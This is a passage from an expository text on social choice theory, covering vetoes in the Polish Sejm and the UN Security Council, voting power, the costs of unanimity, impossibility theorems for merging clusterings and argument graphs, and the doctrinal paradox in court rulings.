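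Duddy and Piggins are more sympathetic to an oligarchy that includes everyone. They think the Pareto extension rule and the strong Pareto rule come as close as possible to meeting Arrow's conditions without a dictator. They prefer the strong Pareto rule because they find transitivity more compelling than the requirement that society rank every pair. They quote the mathematician Robert Aumann, who questioned that requirement even for one person's preferences. A divided society has more reason than an individual to leave a pair unranked.

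But they agree with Gibbard that it is unsatisfactory for a single dissenter to cancel the preference of an otherwise unanimous group. They blame this on the assumption that society either prefers x to y or doesn't. Under what they call the proportional rule, society prefers x to y to a degree equal to the share of people who do. If two people out of three prefer x, the degree is 2/3. Everyone still has a kind of veto, since any dissenter can keep the degree below 1, but nobody can bring it down to 0 alone.

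Whether this weaker veto is possible depends on how transitivity applies to degrees. Suppose one person ranks the options zxy and another ranks them yzx. Under the proportional rule, society prefers x to y to degree 1/2 and y to z to degree 1/2, but it prefers x to z to degree 0, since both people rank z above x. This violates transitivity if two positive degrees must always combine to give a positive one. Duddy and Piggins prove that under such a requirement every oligarch regains the full veto. The proportional rule needs a looser requirement, under which two degrees of 1/2 can combine to give 0.

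That is a reasonable way to describe a group's opinion, but the group may still have to act on it. In the council's profile, society prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each to degree 2/3. If the council follows the preference with the higher degree for each pair, it is using majority rule and gets the same cycle.

Weymark's defence of incomplete rankings is more practical. However many gaps there are, a finite set of options contains at least one maximal option, so the group always has something it can choose. The Pareto rule excludes any option if another would be better for at least one person and worse for no one. This is hard to object to as a first step. But when several options remain, the group needs some other way to choose among them, and most of the power over the decision will lie there. If the town has to keep its present budget until all three council members agree on a new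 one, the member who likes the present budget best can keep it in place by refusing to agree.

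## Vetoes in real assemblies: the Polish Sejm and the UN Security Council

For over a century, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, could stop a session's legislation by objecting. This arrangement is close to the intersection rule and resembles the town's deadlocked budget. The UN Security Council gives a veto to only five of its fifteen members. Despite their vetoes, the five are not an oligarchy, because they can't pass anything by themselves.

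### The liberum veto

Each deputy represented the nobles of one region, and the nobles regarded one another as equals. They thought overruling even one region would violate this equality, so the Sejm tried to get everyone's consent. At first, the other deputies often persuaded or intimidated a dissenter into giving way. If he held out, he blocked only the law he opposed. In 1611, for instance, the Sejm dropped some resolutions and passed others.

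Popular accounts credit the first use of the liberum veto to Władysław Siciński, a deputy from the Trakai region, in 1652. He vetoed only an extension of the session beyond its legal time limit, but this set a precedent. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, used the veto to end a session before it had finished its work. The 1688 session broke up before the deputies had elected a marshal to preside over it.

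By then, the Sejm treated everything it adopted in a session as a single whole, so one objection also cancelled laws that nobody opposed. This is harsher than the intersection rule, which decides each item separately. Suppose a session considers twenty laws, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being unopposed. The intersection rule passes nineteen of them on average. The Sejm's rule passes all twenty about 36 percent of the time and otherwise passes none.

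The later Sejm therefore violated two conditions that every oligarchy meets. It violated independence because whether one law passed depended on what deputies thought of another, and unanimity because a law that everyone supported could fail. It matches the intersection rule only if we count a session's legislation as one item. The Sejm's rule treated all deputies alike, but peasants, who made up most of the population, had no deputies.

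About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures to the liberum veto. Failures became more common late in this period. Under Augustus II, who reigned with an interruption from 1697 to 1733, only 8 of 18 sessions passed any legislation, and over the next thirty years only one session did.

The veto also made it cheap for outsiders to interfere. If all 101 members of an assembly support a proposal, a foreign power must bribe 51 of them to defeat it under majority rule, but only one under the intersection rule. Russia and Prussia used bribed deputies to block reforms that would have strengthened the Commonwealth.

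Reformers could get around the veto by calling a confederated Sejm, a session in which it didn't apply. In the 1760s the Sejm introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, and in 1791 a confederated Sejm abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of 3 May. By the end of 1795, the Commonwealth's neighbours had divided up all its territory. Many historians count the veto among the main causes of this collapse. But the Sejm that ratified the second partition in 1793, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, was a confederated one, so no single deputy could veto the partition.

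### Five vetoes, nine votes

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour. It also fails if any permanent member votes against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. A permanent member can abstain without blocking it.

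Two votes on 30 October 2026 illustrate both requirements. The Council was deciding what to do with the UN mission in Western Sahara, a mostly Moroccan-controlled territory where the Polisario Front is fighting for independence. An American draft won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft then won three votes, with one against and eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The United States voted against the Russian draft, but Lederer (2026) notes in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that it didn't need its veto, since the draft was well short of nine votes.

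In an oligarchy of five, a single member couldn't have passed the Russian draft either, but all five together could. On the Council, even the five permanent members together are four votes short. A group like this, whose members each have a veto but have no joint power to decide, is a collegium. (Some theorists use the word more broadly, for any group of veto-holders, including an oligarchy.)

If nobody abstains, the Council's winning coalitions are the sets that contain all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. They don't form a filter, because the overlap of two winning coalitions can be a losing one. For example, the permanent members win with elected members 1 to 4 and also with elected members 5 to 8, but these two coalitions share only the permanent members, who can't win alone.

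By Gibbard's theorem, a rule like this can't always give quasi-transitive preferences. Suppose policy z is in force and the members rank three policies as follows.

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Five permanent members | xyz |
| Elected members 1 to 4 | zxy |
| Elected members 5 to 8 | yzx |
| Elected members 9 and 10 | zyx |

If each member votes for the policy it prefers, the Council replaces z with y by nine votes, and then y with x by another nine. But a direct proposal to replace z with x fails, because only the five permanent members vote for it. The order of proposals therefore affects the result, whereas an oligarchy of the five would choose x over z directly. The vetoes do prevent cycles, because the Council can only change to a policy that all five permanent members prefer to the current one, so it can never return to a policy it has replaced.

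### How much power the five have

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in 1954. In their model, members support a resolution one at a time, in random order. The member whose support first gives the resolution enough votes to pass is pivotal, and a member's Shapley-Shubik index is its chance of being pivotal.

An elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth and the eight before it are the five permanent members and three other elected ones. The chance of coming ninth is 1/15. There are 3,003 ways to choose eight of the other fourteen members, and 84 of them contain all five permanent members. The index of an elected member is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019. One member is pivotal in every ordering, so the fifteen indices add up to 1. The ten elected members together have about 0.019, which leaves about 0.981 for the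 permanent members, or about 0.196 each.

In a true oligarchy of five, each oligarch would have an index of 0.2 and everyone else would have 0. By this measure, the Council is very nearly an oligarchy, and a permanent member has about 105 times as much power as an elected one.

The ratio is only about ten if we instead use influence, the measure applied earlier to the three partners. A permanent member's vote matters in 848 of the 16,384 ways the others can vote, and an elected member's in 84. Influence gives every pattern of votes equal weight, and in most patterns the members are fairly evenly split. The Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to patterns in which nearly everyone agrees. In those patterns, one permanent member can still defeat the resolution, but no elected member's vote is needed.

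Both measures ignore abstentions, which matter on the Council. If all five permanent members abstained, nine elected members could pass a resolution. Any seven elected members can also block a resolution by withholding their votes, since that leaves only eight votes.

### The case for a veto

Polish nobles saw the liberum veto as part of their "Golden Liberty" because it limited what a king or a majority could do to them. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč argues that the veto helped make the rule of law and religious tolerance normal in Poland while despotism and religious hatred were devastating much of Europe.

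The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a more general defence of unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib, they consider how a rational person would choose a decision rule before knowing which decisions will come up. She would take into account both the harm other people may do her, including through collective decisions, and the time and effort needed to reach agreement. If every decision requires unanimity, she can block any that would harm her, but agreement is hardest to reach.

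Buchanan and Tullock advise choosing the rule that minimises the sum of the two costs. By this standard, unanimity is sensible when a bad decision could greatly harm a member, but not for every decision. The political scientist Douglas Rae doubted whether the two costs could be added on a single scale.

Supporters of the Security Council's veto make a different argument, that the UN would break down if it tried to enforce a binding decision against a great power. A majority can outvote a great power but may not be able to make it comply without a war. On this view, the veto stops the Council from making decisions that would be disastrous to carry out, and it gives the great powers a reason to stay in the organisation.

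This is a serious argument for letting a permanent member block action against itself, but it doesn't justify a veto over every non-procedural question. The decision on the future of a mission in Western Sahara, for example, involved no proposal to use force against Russia.

### What unanimity costs

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) compared rules by how often they disappoint a member, either by rejecting a proposal she wants or passing one she opposes. He assumed that members vote independently, are equally likely to vote yes or no, and care equally about every proposal. The table applies this approach to a committee of five.

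| Yes votes needed | She wants it and it fails | She opposes it and it passes | She gets her way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 34.4% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 0% | 53.1% |

Unanimity protects her completely from unwanted changes, as Buchanan and Tullock say, but it denies her nearly all the changes she wants. She gets her way only slightly more often than if the committee tossed a coin. Majority rule does best, in line with the Rae-Taylor theorem, which Taylor proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969). Buchanan and Tullock also suggested that simple majority voting tends to have the lowest cost in circumstances that Rae thought comparable to those he analyzed.

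However the members vote, siding with the larger camp satisfies more of them than siding with the smaller one, so majority rule always satisfies the greatest possible number. If the members' prospects are alike, it also gives each of them the best chance of getting her way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) shows that the first result holds for any probabilities, even if votes are correlated.

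They also give an example in which unanimity does very badly. Suppose every proposal has exactly one opponent, and each member is equally likely to be that opponent. Every proposal then fails, so in an assembly of 100, each member gets their way only 1 percent of the time. All of them would do better under a rule that always made the opposite decision. With an odd number of members, majority rule is the only anonymous rule that guarantees, whatever the probabilities, that at least one member gets their way more than half the time.

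A veto can be defended on the grounds that an unwanted change is often worse than missing a wanted one. Such attitudes, which Rae called "positional preferences", can make a stricter rule than majority the best one, but the difference has to be very large to justify unanimity. If all but one of n members support a proposal, rejecting it disappoints n − 1 members and spares one. Unanimity therefore does better than a rule that allows one dissenter only if an unwanted change is more than n − 1 times as bad as missing a wanted one. That is more than four times as bad with five members, and more than 99 times with 100. A decision that risks war between great powers might be that bad, but most of a parliament's business wouldn't be.

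The minority may also care more about the outcome than the majority. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger 2010) finds that everyone can then be better off, before knowing which side they will be on, if the group follows a majority only when it is large and otherwise chooses at random. This supports giving minorities more protection, but the rule protects those who want change as much as those who oppose it, whereas a veto protects only those who prefer that the group do nothing.

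Inaction doesn't always preserve the status quo. The American draft on Western Sahara would have extended the peacekeeping mission until April 2027, and the Russian draft until October 2027. Neither passed, so the mission's mandate expired the next day, as Lederer reports.

A veto also lets its holder demand something in return for not using it. Suppose five countries would each gain 10 million euros from a joint project. Under majority rule, the others can outvote a country that refuses to agree. Under unanimity, that country can threaten to block the project unless the others give it part of their 40 million, even though it wants the project too. If several countries try this, the project may fail although all five would benefit.

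Some European Union member states complain of similar bargaining over foreign policy, where most decisions require unanimity. In September 2026 eleven of them, including France, Germany and Spain, called for more decisions by qualified majority, which requires more than half the votes but not all. In a letter quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they warned that if the search for consensus prevented common action, "we will have legitimacy but no strength". They also asked governments to stop linking foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes and to make more use of "constructive abstention", which lets a state stand aside without blocking the others.

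Governments can adopt these habits without changing the rule, but a general move to majority voting would need the consent of every member state, including those that want to keep their vetoes. The Security Council has the same difficulty, because an amendment to the UN Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

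## Merging clusterings of the same data: why only dictators and oligarchs remain

When several programs sort the same data and someone wants to combine the results one pair of data points at a time, oligarchies and dictatorships are again the only rules that work. These rules give at least one program a veto, though there seems to be no reason to do so, since programs don't have interests to protect as governments that hold on to vetoes do.

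Clustering divides data points into groups, or clusters, of similar points. A hospital might cluster its patients by symptoms, or an advertiser might cluster its customers by what they buy. Different algorithms give different clusterings, and there is often no way to tell which is correct. Consensus clustering is the search for a compromise between them.

### Three points and three algorithms

Here the agents are algorithms, and each item is a statement that two points belong to the same cluster. Suppose algorithm 1 joins a and b, algorithm 2 joins b and c, and algorithm 3 joins all three points.

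| | a with b | b with c | a with c | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | yes | no | no | {a, b}, {c} |
| Algorithm 2 | no | yes | no | {a}, {b, c} |
| Algorithm 3 | yes | yes | yes | {a, b, c} |
| Majority rule | yes | yes | no | Not a clustering |
| Intersection rule | no | no | no | {a}, {b}, {c} |

Majority rule joins a with b and b with c but keeps a apart from c. No clustering can do this, because a and c would both have to be in b's cluster. As in Condorcet's cycle, each individual relation is transitive but the majority relation isn't. Three points have five possible clusterings, so three algorithms can produce 125 profiles, and majority rule fails to give a clustering in 18 of them.

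The intersection rule always produces a clustering, but here it separates all three points even though every algorithm joined at least two. The same happens in 42 of the 64 profiles in which every algorithm joins at least two points.

One could repair the majority result by joining a and c as well, but with more points this kind of repair can go too far. Suppose there is a fourth point, d, and the algorithms return these clusterings:

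- Algorithm 1: {a, b}, {c, d}
- Algorithm 2: {a, b, c}, {d}
- Algorithm 3: {a}, {b, c, d}

Majorities of the algorithms join a with b, b with c, and c with d. The repair then puts all four points in one cluster, even though no algorithm joined a with d.

### Only oligarchies work pair by pair

B. G. Mirkin was probably the first to study this problem axiomatically, in 1975. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of equivalence relations*, proved a very similar result. (An equivalence relation is a clustering written as a list of joined pairs.) With three or more points and finitely many algorithms, any rule that always combines clusterings into a clustering and satisfies unanimity, groundedness and independence is an oligarchy, meaning that it joins two points exactly when every algorithm in some fixed group joins them.

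With three algorithms and three points, 262,144 rules satisfy unanimity, groundedness and independence, but only seven of them, the oligarchies, always produce a clustering.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the agents are. In Fishburn and Rubinstein's setting, they can be attributes of the things being sorted. A library might shelve two books together when they have the same language and subject, whatever the colour of their covers. This is an oligarchy of two attributes out of three, and ignoring the third is not unfair to anyone. A difference in either language or subject is enough to keep two books apart. This veto is appropriate because a French novel and a German novel differ in language, however similar they are otherwise.

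Clustering algorithms are different because each one imperfectly estimates the same hidden structure. If nine algorithms put two patients in the same cluster and a tenth separates them, the tenth is probably wrong, but an oligarchy that includes it still separates the patients.

### Ruling out the useless clustering

A clustering that puts every point in its own cluster is uninformative. Endriss and Grandi therefore require every algorithm, and the combined clustering, to put at least two points in the same cluster. Only dictatorships then remain, which means the combined clustering always matches the output of one fixed algorithm and the others are unnecessary.

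Endriss and Grandi state this theorem for three or more points, but it needs at least four. With three points and three algorithms, the theorem fails for the rule that joins two points when an odd number of algorithms join them. In the example above, this rule joins only a and c, the one pair that lacks a majority. Nobody would want to use it, and if we also require monotonicity, only dictatorships remain with three points too.

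The same reasoning applies to a more practical requirement, a limit on the number of clusters. Suppose an advertiser can afford five versions of a campaign and so wants to divide its customers into at most five clusters. If there are more than five customers and every algorithm produces at most five clusters, then a rule that meets the three conditions and always stays within the limit must be a dictatorship. The same holds for any limit of three or more, as long as there are more points than permitted clusters.

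Forbidding the opposite extreme, a single cluster containing everything, does not have this effect. An oligarchy can split its members' clusters but never merge them, so it puts everything in one cluster only if every member does.

Endriss and Grandi conclude that no useful method of consensus clustering can treat each pair of points independently. This makes independence the obvious condition to give up. Dropping it may reward dishonest voting in an election, but clustering algorithms don't misreport their output to influence the result.

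One alternative is to choose the clustering that disagrees with the submitted ones on the fewest pairs in total. In the three-point example, the three submitted clusterings tie with four disagreements each, while separating all the points has five and joining only a and c has six. The main drawback of this method is computation time. Endriss and Grandi note that rules of this kind are typically intractable for large inputs, whereas a rule that counts votes on each pair is fast. A representative-voter rule, such as the one that returns the submitted clustering closest to the majority result, is also fast and always returns a proper clustering.

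### The proof

Independence means that winning coalitions describe the rule completely, although each pair of points may at first have its own list of them. Unanimity implies that the coalition of all agents wins for every pair, and groundedness implies that the empty coalition never wins.

The first step shows that all pairs have the same winning coalitions. Suppose a coalition C wins for the pair a and b. Let the members of C join a, b and c, and let everyone else join only b and c. The rule joins a with b because C wins for that pair, and b with c because everyone joins them. Since the result must be a clustering, the rule also joins a with c. Only the members of C joined a with c, so C wins for this pair too. Repeating the argument with other points shows that C wins for every pair.

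Next, take two winning coalitions, C and D, and consider the following profile.

| Agents | Points they join |
|---|---|
| In both C and D | a, b and c |
| Only in C | a and b |
| Only in D | b and c |
| In neither | None of the three |

Exactly the members of C join a with b, and exactly the members of D join b with c. The rule therefore joins both pairs, and it must also join a with c to produce a clustering. Only the agents in both coalitions join a with c, so the overlap of C and D is a winning coalition. Majority rule fails at this step because two majorities may share only a minority, as in the opening example, where they share only algorithm 3.

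A similar profile shows that adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Suppose the members of a winning coalition C join all three points, some other agents join only a and c, and everyone else keeps the three points apart. The rule joins a with b and b with c, since C supports both, and so it joins a with c. Only C and the other agents who join a with c support this last pair, so together they form a winning coalition.

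The winning coalitions therefore form a filter. As we saw at the start, when there are finitely many agents, such a filter has a smallest winning coalition, whose members are the oligarchs.

The dictatorship theorem also requires the result to join at least two points. For any coalition C, suppose its members join only a and b, and everyone else joins only b and c. By groundedness, the rule can't join any other pair, so it must join one of these two. Either C or its complement therefore wins, and a filter with this property is an ultrafilter.

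If the winning coalitions form an ultrafilter, we can shrink the oligarchy to a single agent. If we split a winning coalition into two parts, either the first part wins or everyone outside it does. In the second case, the overlap between those outsiders and the original coalition also wins, and this overlap is the second part. So one of the two parts always wins, and we can keep splitting the winning part until only one agent is left, who is the dictator. If we split as evenly as possible each time, a coalition of eight agents takes three steps, and a coalition of a thousand takes at most ten.

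The proof also shows why the dictatorship theorem needs a fourth point. In the second step, some agents keep a, b and c apart. If every agent has to join something, these agents need another point, d, so that they can join a and d.

### Which requirements lead to which rules

The proof uses little that is special to clusterings. Endriss and Grandi therefore state it for networks in general, where an item is a link from one thing to another, such as "x is at least as good as y". They name the three features that a required property needs:

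- It is contagious if, in suitable circumstances, accepting one link forces the acceptance of a neighbouring link, and these effects reach the whole network.
- It is implicative if accepting two particular links can force the acceptance of a third.
- It is disjunctive if there are circumstances in which the network must contain at least one of two links.

The exact definitions also require enough freedom to build profiles like those in the proof. The oligarchy theorem covers every property that is contagious and implicative, and the dictatorship theorem covers those that are also disjunctive. Both theorems require at least three things to link, and neither covers links from a thing to itself.

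| Required of every view and of the result | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry (every link goes both ways) | no | no | no | Many, including majority rule |
| Completeness (a link between any two things) | no | no | yes | Many, including the union rule |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | no | Only oligarchies |
| Transitivity and symmetry, as in clusterings | yes | yes | no | Only oligarchies |
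| Transitivity and completeness, as in rankings | yes | yes | yes | Only dictatorships |
| Connectedness (if x has links to y and z, there is a link between y and z) | yes | yes | yes | Only dictatorships |

The union rule accepts whatever at least one agent accepts. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings that must be transitive and complete, while Weymark's result applies to rankings that must be transitive but can leave some pairs unranked.

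The theorems restrict what a rule can be, but they don't guarantee that every oligarchy preserves the property in question. For example, an oligarchy can fail to preserve connectedness. Suppose two oligarchs both accept links from x to y and from x to z, but one accepts a link from y to z and the other a link from z to y. Their oligarchy accepts only the first two links, so the result is not connected.

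The table helps identify which requirement produces a dictator. Weymark's rankings with gaps avoid dictatorship, but Endriss (2016) explains in *Collective Rationality in Graph Aggregation* that only dictatorships remain if society must also have one option that is at least as good as every other. This requirement is disjunctive. If everyone puts x and y above all the other options, but some agents put x above y and the rest put y above x, society's best option must be x or y, so one of the two camps wins. In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues had already proved a version in which society's ranking must have a single top level or a single bottom level. A group that leaves options unranked can therefore avoid a dictator only if it accepts that there will sometimes be no best option.

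Some information can't be broken down into relations between pairs. *Aggregating Relational Structures* (Bisht and Kuber, 2019) extends the dictatorship theorem to relations among three or more things. In one of its examples, each voter places the candidates on a line from left to right, which determines which of any three candidates is in the middle. Combining the voters' answers one trio at a time again requires a dictator.

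### Infinitely many agents

The proof uses the fact that there are finitely many agents in two places, to find a smallest winning coalition and to ensure that the splitting stops at a single agent. Both steps can fail if there are infinitely many agents, as there might be in a model that includes all future generations.

Suppose there are infinitely many agents, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the rule accepts an item exactly when all but finitely many of them accept it. If two coalitions each leave out only finitely many agents, so does their overlap, and so does any coalition containing either of them. The winning coalitions therefore form a filter, and the rule always turns clusterings into a clustering. But for each agent, the coalition of everyone else wins, so the overlap of all the winning coalitions is empty. No agent has a veto, and the rule is therefore not an oligarchy.

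This rule is often indecisive. If the odd-numbered agents prefer x to y and the even-numbered agents prefer y to x, neither camp wins. To rank every pair of options, the rule needs an ultrafilter, which guarantees that one camp wins every such split. Fishburn showed in 1970 that an infinite society can have an ultrafilter with no dictator, and therefore a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions.

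Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, argued that dictatorship survives in another form. If the agents are sorted into a thousand groups by the last three digits of their numbers, exactly one group is a winning coalition under an ultrafilter, so a thousandth of the population can overrule everyone else. Sorting that group by the previous three digits leaves a millionth, and this can be repeated forever. If the rule has no dictator, no agent belongs to every winning coalition, but mathematicians can add an ideal agent to the society as the limit of these coalitions. The social ranking then follows the preferences of this agent, who is called an invisible dictator.

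Such a rule satisfies non-dictatorship but treats agents very unequally. Suppose the odd-numbered agents win against the even-numbered ones. If each odd-numbered agent exchanges views with the next even-numbered agent, the result reverses, although each option has as many supporters as before. Anonymity therefore excludes invisible dictators as well as ordinary ones, at least if it covers exchanges among infinitely many agents.

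The early proofs showed that these rules exist without constructing one, so they gave no way to find out whether the odd or the even camp wins. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gives a concrete example and a way to work out which option society prefers. The method relies on an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can.

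### Conflicting default rules

Artificial intelligence researchers met the same problem when they tried to formalise common sense. People often reason by default, accepting a conclusion that is normally right unless they have evidence against it. Defaults can conflict. For example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican.

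By 1991 there were several theories of default reasoning, each with its own criterion for preferring some conclusions to others. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, asked whether a general method could combine them all. They treated each criterion as an agent that ranks possible states of belief, perhaps leaving some pairs unranked. Their conditions resemble Arrow's, but they replace completeness with conflict resolution, which requires the combined ranking to compare any two states that at least one criterion compares, even if it only declares a tie. They proved that every method that meets all the conditions except non-dictatorship has a dictator.

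Without conflict resolution, the program can use the intersection rule, which gives it no preference whenever its criteria disagree. Doyle and Wellman point out that this caution isn't always rational. They imagine a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay. The hay is near and the apples are far away. If the donkey refuses to choose because its criteria conflict, it starves.

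Doyle and Wellman's alternative is a fixed order of priority. The first criterion settles every comparison on which it has a preference, the second settles what the first leaves open, and so on. The top criterion is more like Arrow's dictator than like an agent whose view the rule copies. Copying the top criterion exactly would violate conflict resolution wherever that criterion doesn't compare two states and another does.

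The ban on dictators needs a different justification here, since inference criteria are not owed equal treatment. Doyle and Wellman say they would not object in principle to a single criterion that covered everything. They complain that nobody has one, and that a fixed order of priority gives each criterion too much or too little authority.

One of their examples is predicting whether the New York Mets will win a baseball game. The most relevant past games are those at the same ground, with the same pitcher and the same key player, but there may be too few of them to be reliable. A sensible forecaster would rely on these games if there were 200 of them and on a broader sample if there were only three. A forecaster who always puts relevance first would rely on the three games, and one who always puts sample size first would ignore the 200.

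Numerical strengths would solve this problem. If the strength of each criterion's preference for one state over another were measured on a scale that allowed comparisons between criteria, a program could add up weighted scores. Doyle and Wellman doubted that designers would want to assign a number to every possible interpretation, but thought that programs might learn useful numbers from experience.

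In 2003, Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann proposed a method of merging beliefs that avoids a dictator. It replaces completeness with negative transitivity and modifies independence, and they stressed the importance of both changes. But negative transitivity, like completeness, is disjunctive, so Endriss and Grandi conclude that only the change to independence avoids the impossibility.

### Merging argument graphs

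In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a network whose points are arguments and whose links are attacks from one argument on another. If the attacks form no cycle, it is clear which arguments to accept. An argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat all of its attackers.

People may disagree about which arguments attack which. Suppose there are three arguments, A, B and C, and three people see these attacks:

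| | Attacks | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A on B, B on C | A and C |
| Person 2 | B on C, C on A | A and B |
| Person 3 | C on A, A on B | B and C |
| Majority rule | A on B, B on C, C on A | Unclear |
| Intersection rule | None | A, B and C |

Each person's network has no cycles, but the majority's network has one, so it doesn't settle which arguments to accept. The intersection rule avoids the cycle but accepts all three arguments, although each person rejects one of them. A veto here blocks attacks, so it allows arguments that those attacks would have defeated, which makes it less cautious than a veto normally is.

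The oligarchy and dictatorship theorems don't apply if the only requirement is the absence of cycles, because that requirement is neither contagious nor implicative nor disjunctive. Every oligarchy meets it, but so do other rules. Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari pointed out in 2008 that a collegium like the Security Council's permanent members is enough to prevent cycles. If person 1 has a veto, the merged network contains only attacks that she accepts, and since her own network has no cycles, the merged one has none either.

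If there are more people than arguments, the group can avoid cycles without giving anyone a veto. It can accept every attack that at most one person rejects, which rules out cycles for the same reason that requiring three votes out of four did with three options.

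## A court ruling on connected questions

Three judges are hearing a claim for breach of contract. They have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant did something it forbade, and whether the defendant is liable. All three accept that the defendant is liable exactly when the answers to the first two questions are both yes. They vote as follows.

| | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
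|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority rule | yes | yes | no |

A court finds by two votes to one that there was a contract, by two to one that it was breached, and by two to one that the defendant is not liable. The court's combined findings violate the law even though each judge applied it correctly. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, later called the doctrinal paradox, in 1986. It has the same form as Condorcet's cycle, in which the questions are whether A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

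If each of three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four views that the law permits, majority rule contradicts the law in 6 of the 64 profiles, or about 9 percent. The figure is 20 percent with nine judges and approaches 25 percent in very large courts. Each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so in a very large court both win one about a quarter of the time. Liability almost always loses there, because only about a quarter of the judges accept both premises and vote for it.

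### The equation behind the paradox

Let x be the list of votes on the contract and y the list of votes on the breach, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A judge votes for liability if she votes yes on both premises, so the list of votes on liability is x ∧ y, where ∧ means "and" and applies to each judge separately. If the court uses the same rule f for every question, it obeys the law in every profile exactly when

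f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y) for all x and y.

In the example, x is (1, 1, 0), y is (1, 0, 1) and x ∧ y is (1, 0, 0). Under majority rule, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

The judges who vote for liability are those who find both a contract and a breach, so the equation requires the overlap of two coalitions to win exactly when both coalitions win. This is the filter condition from the clustering proof, and it again leaves only oligarchies, apart from the constant rules that always answer yes or always answer no. Of the 256 possible rules for three judges, only the seven oligarchies and the two constant rules satisfy the equation. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, credit this result to Christian List and Philip Pettit.

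The court can't avoid this problem by using different rules for different questions, such as unanimity for the contract and a simple majority for the breach. Suppose all the judges find a breach, so the court does too. Each judge then votes the same way on liability as on the contract, so the court must give both questions the same answer. This holds for any pattern of votes on the contract, so the rules for liability and the contract must be identical. By the same argument, so must the rules for liability and the breach. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama 2010) shows that the only other consistent option is to always answer no to one premise and to liability, with any rule for the other premise.

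### What an oligarchy gives up

An oligarchy in this equation answers no whenever its members disagree, which suits a court where the claimant has to prove her case.

| Rule | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship of judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Oligarchy of judges 1 and 2 | yes | no | no |
| Intersection rule | no | no | no |

The oligarchy of judges 1 and 2 ignores judge 3, whose vote would have created a majority for breach, and rejects the claim because it finds no breach. An oligarchy of judges 1 and 3 would also reject the claim, but because it would find no contract. The court's reason therefore depends on which judge it ignores.

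The intersection rule treats the judges equally but rejects both of the majority's findings. It also commits the court to holding that there was neither a contract nor a breach, which none of its judges believes. The rule usually accepts few propositions, so claimants will find it hard to win.

Suppose the court must also decide who pays the legal costs, and the defendant must pay them if the claimant has proved at least one of her two points. In the example, all three judges think she has. Under the intersection rule, the court orders the defendant to pay because the claimant has proved at least one point, but it also rules that she has proved neither.

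Adding this fourth question leaves dictatorship as the court's only option. A question that depends on "or" requires f(x ∨ y) = f(x) ∨ f(y), where ∨ means "or". The non-constant solutions mirror oligarchies, in that any member of a fixed group can force a yes. The question of liability still requires an oligarchy, in which any member can force a no. A group can have both features only if it has a single member, since two members who disagreed would each have to prevail.

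"And" and "or" are unusual in allowing so many aggregation rules. *Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) reports a classification by Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman that covers every way a conclusion can depend on yes-or-no premises. For example, if the defendant is liable when at least two of three conditions hold, only a dictatorship is always consistent and respects unanimity.

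### Which questions require a dictator

Dokow and Holzman also found the exact conditions under which a set of questions requires a dictator. *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (Szegedy and Xu, 2018) states the theorem for rules that satisfy unanimity and independence and answer every question consistently. Dictatorships are the only such rules exactly when the questions are "totally blocked" and not "affine".

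Questions are totally blocked if a chain of inferences leads from any answer to any other, where each step may use answers to further questions as extra premises. The three contract questions are not totally blocked. "Liable" leads to "contract", and "contract" leads to "no breach" if we add "not liable", but no chain leads from a no to a yes, so an oligarchy can safely answer no when its members disagree. Adding the question about costs allows an inference from a no to a yes, because if the claimant has proved at least one point and there was no contract, there must have been a breach.

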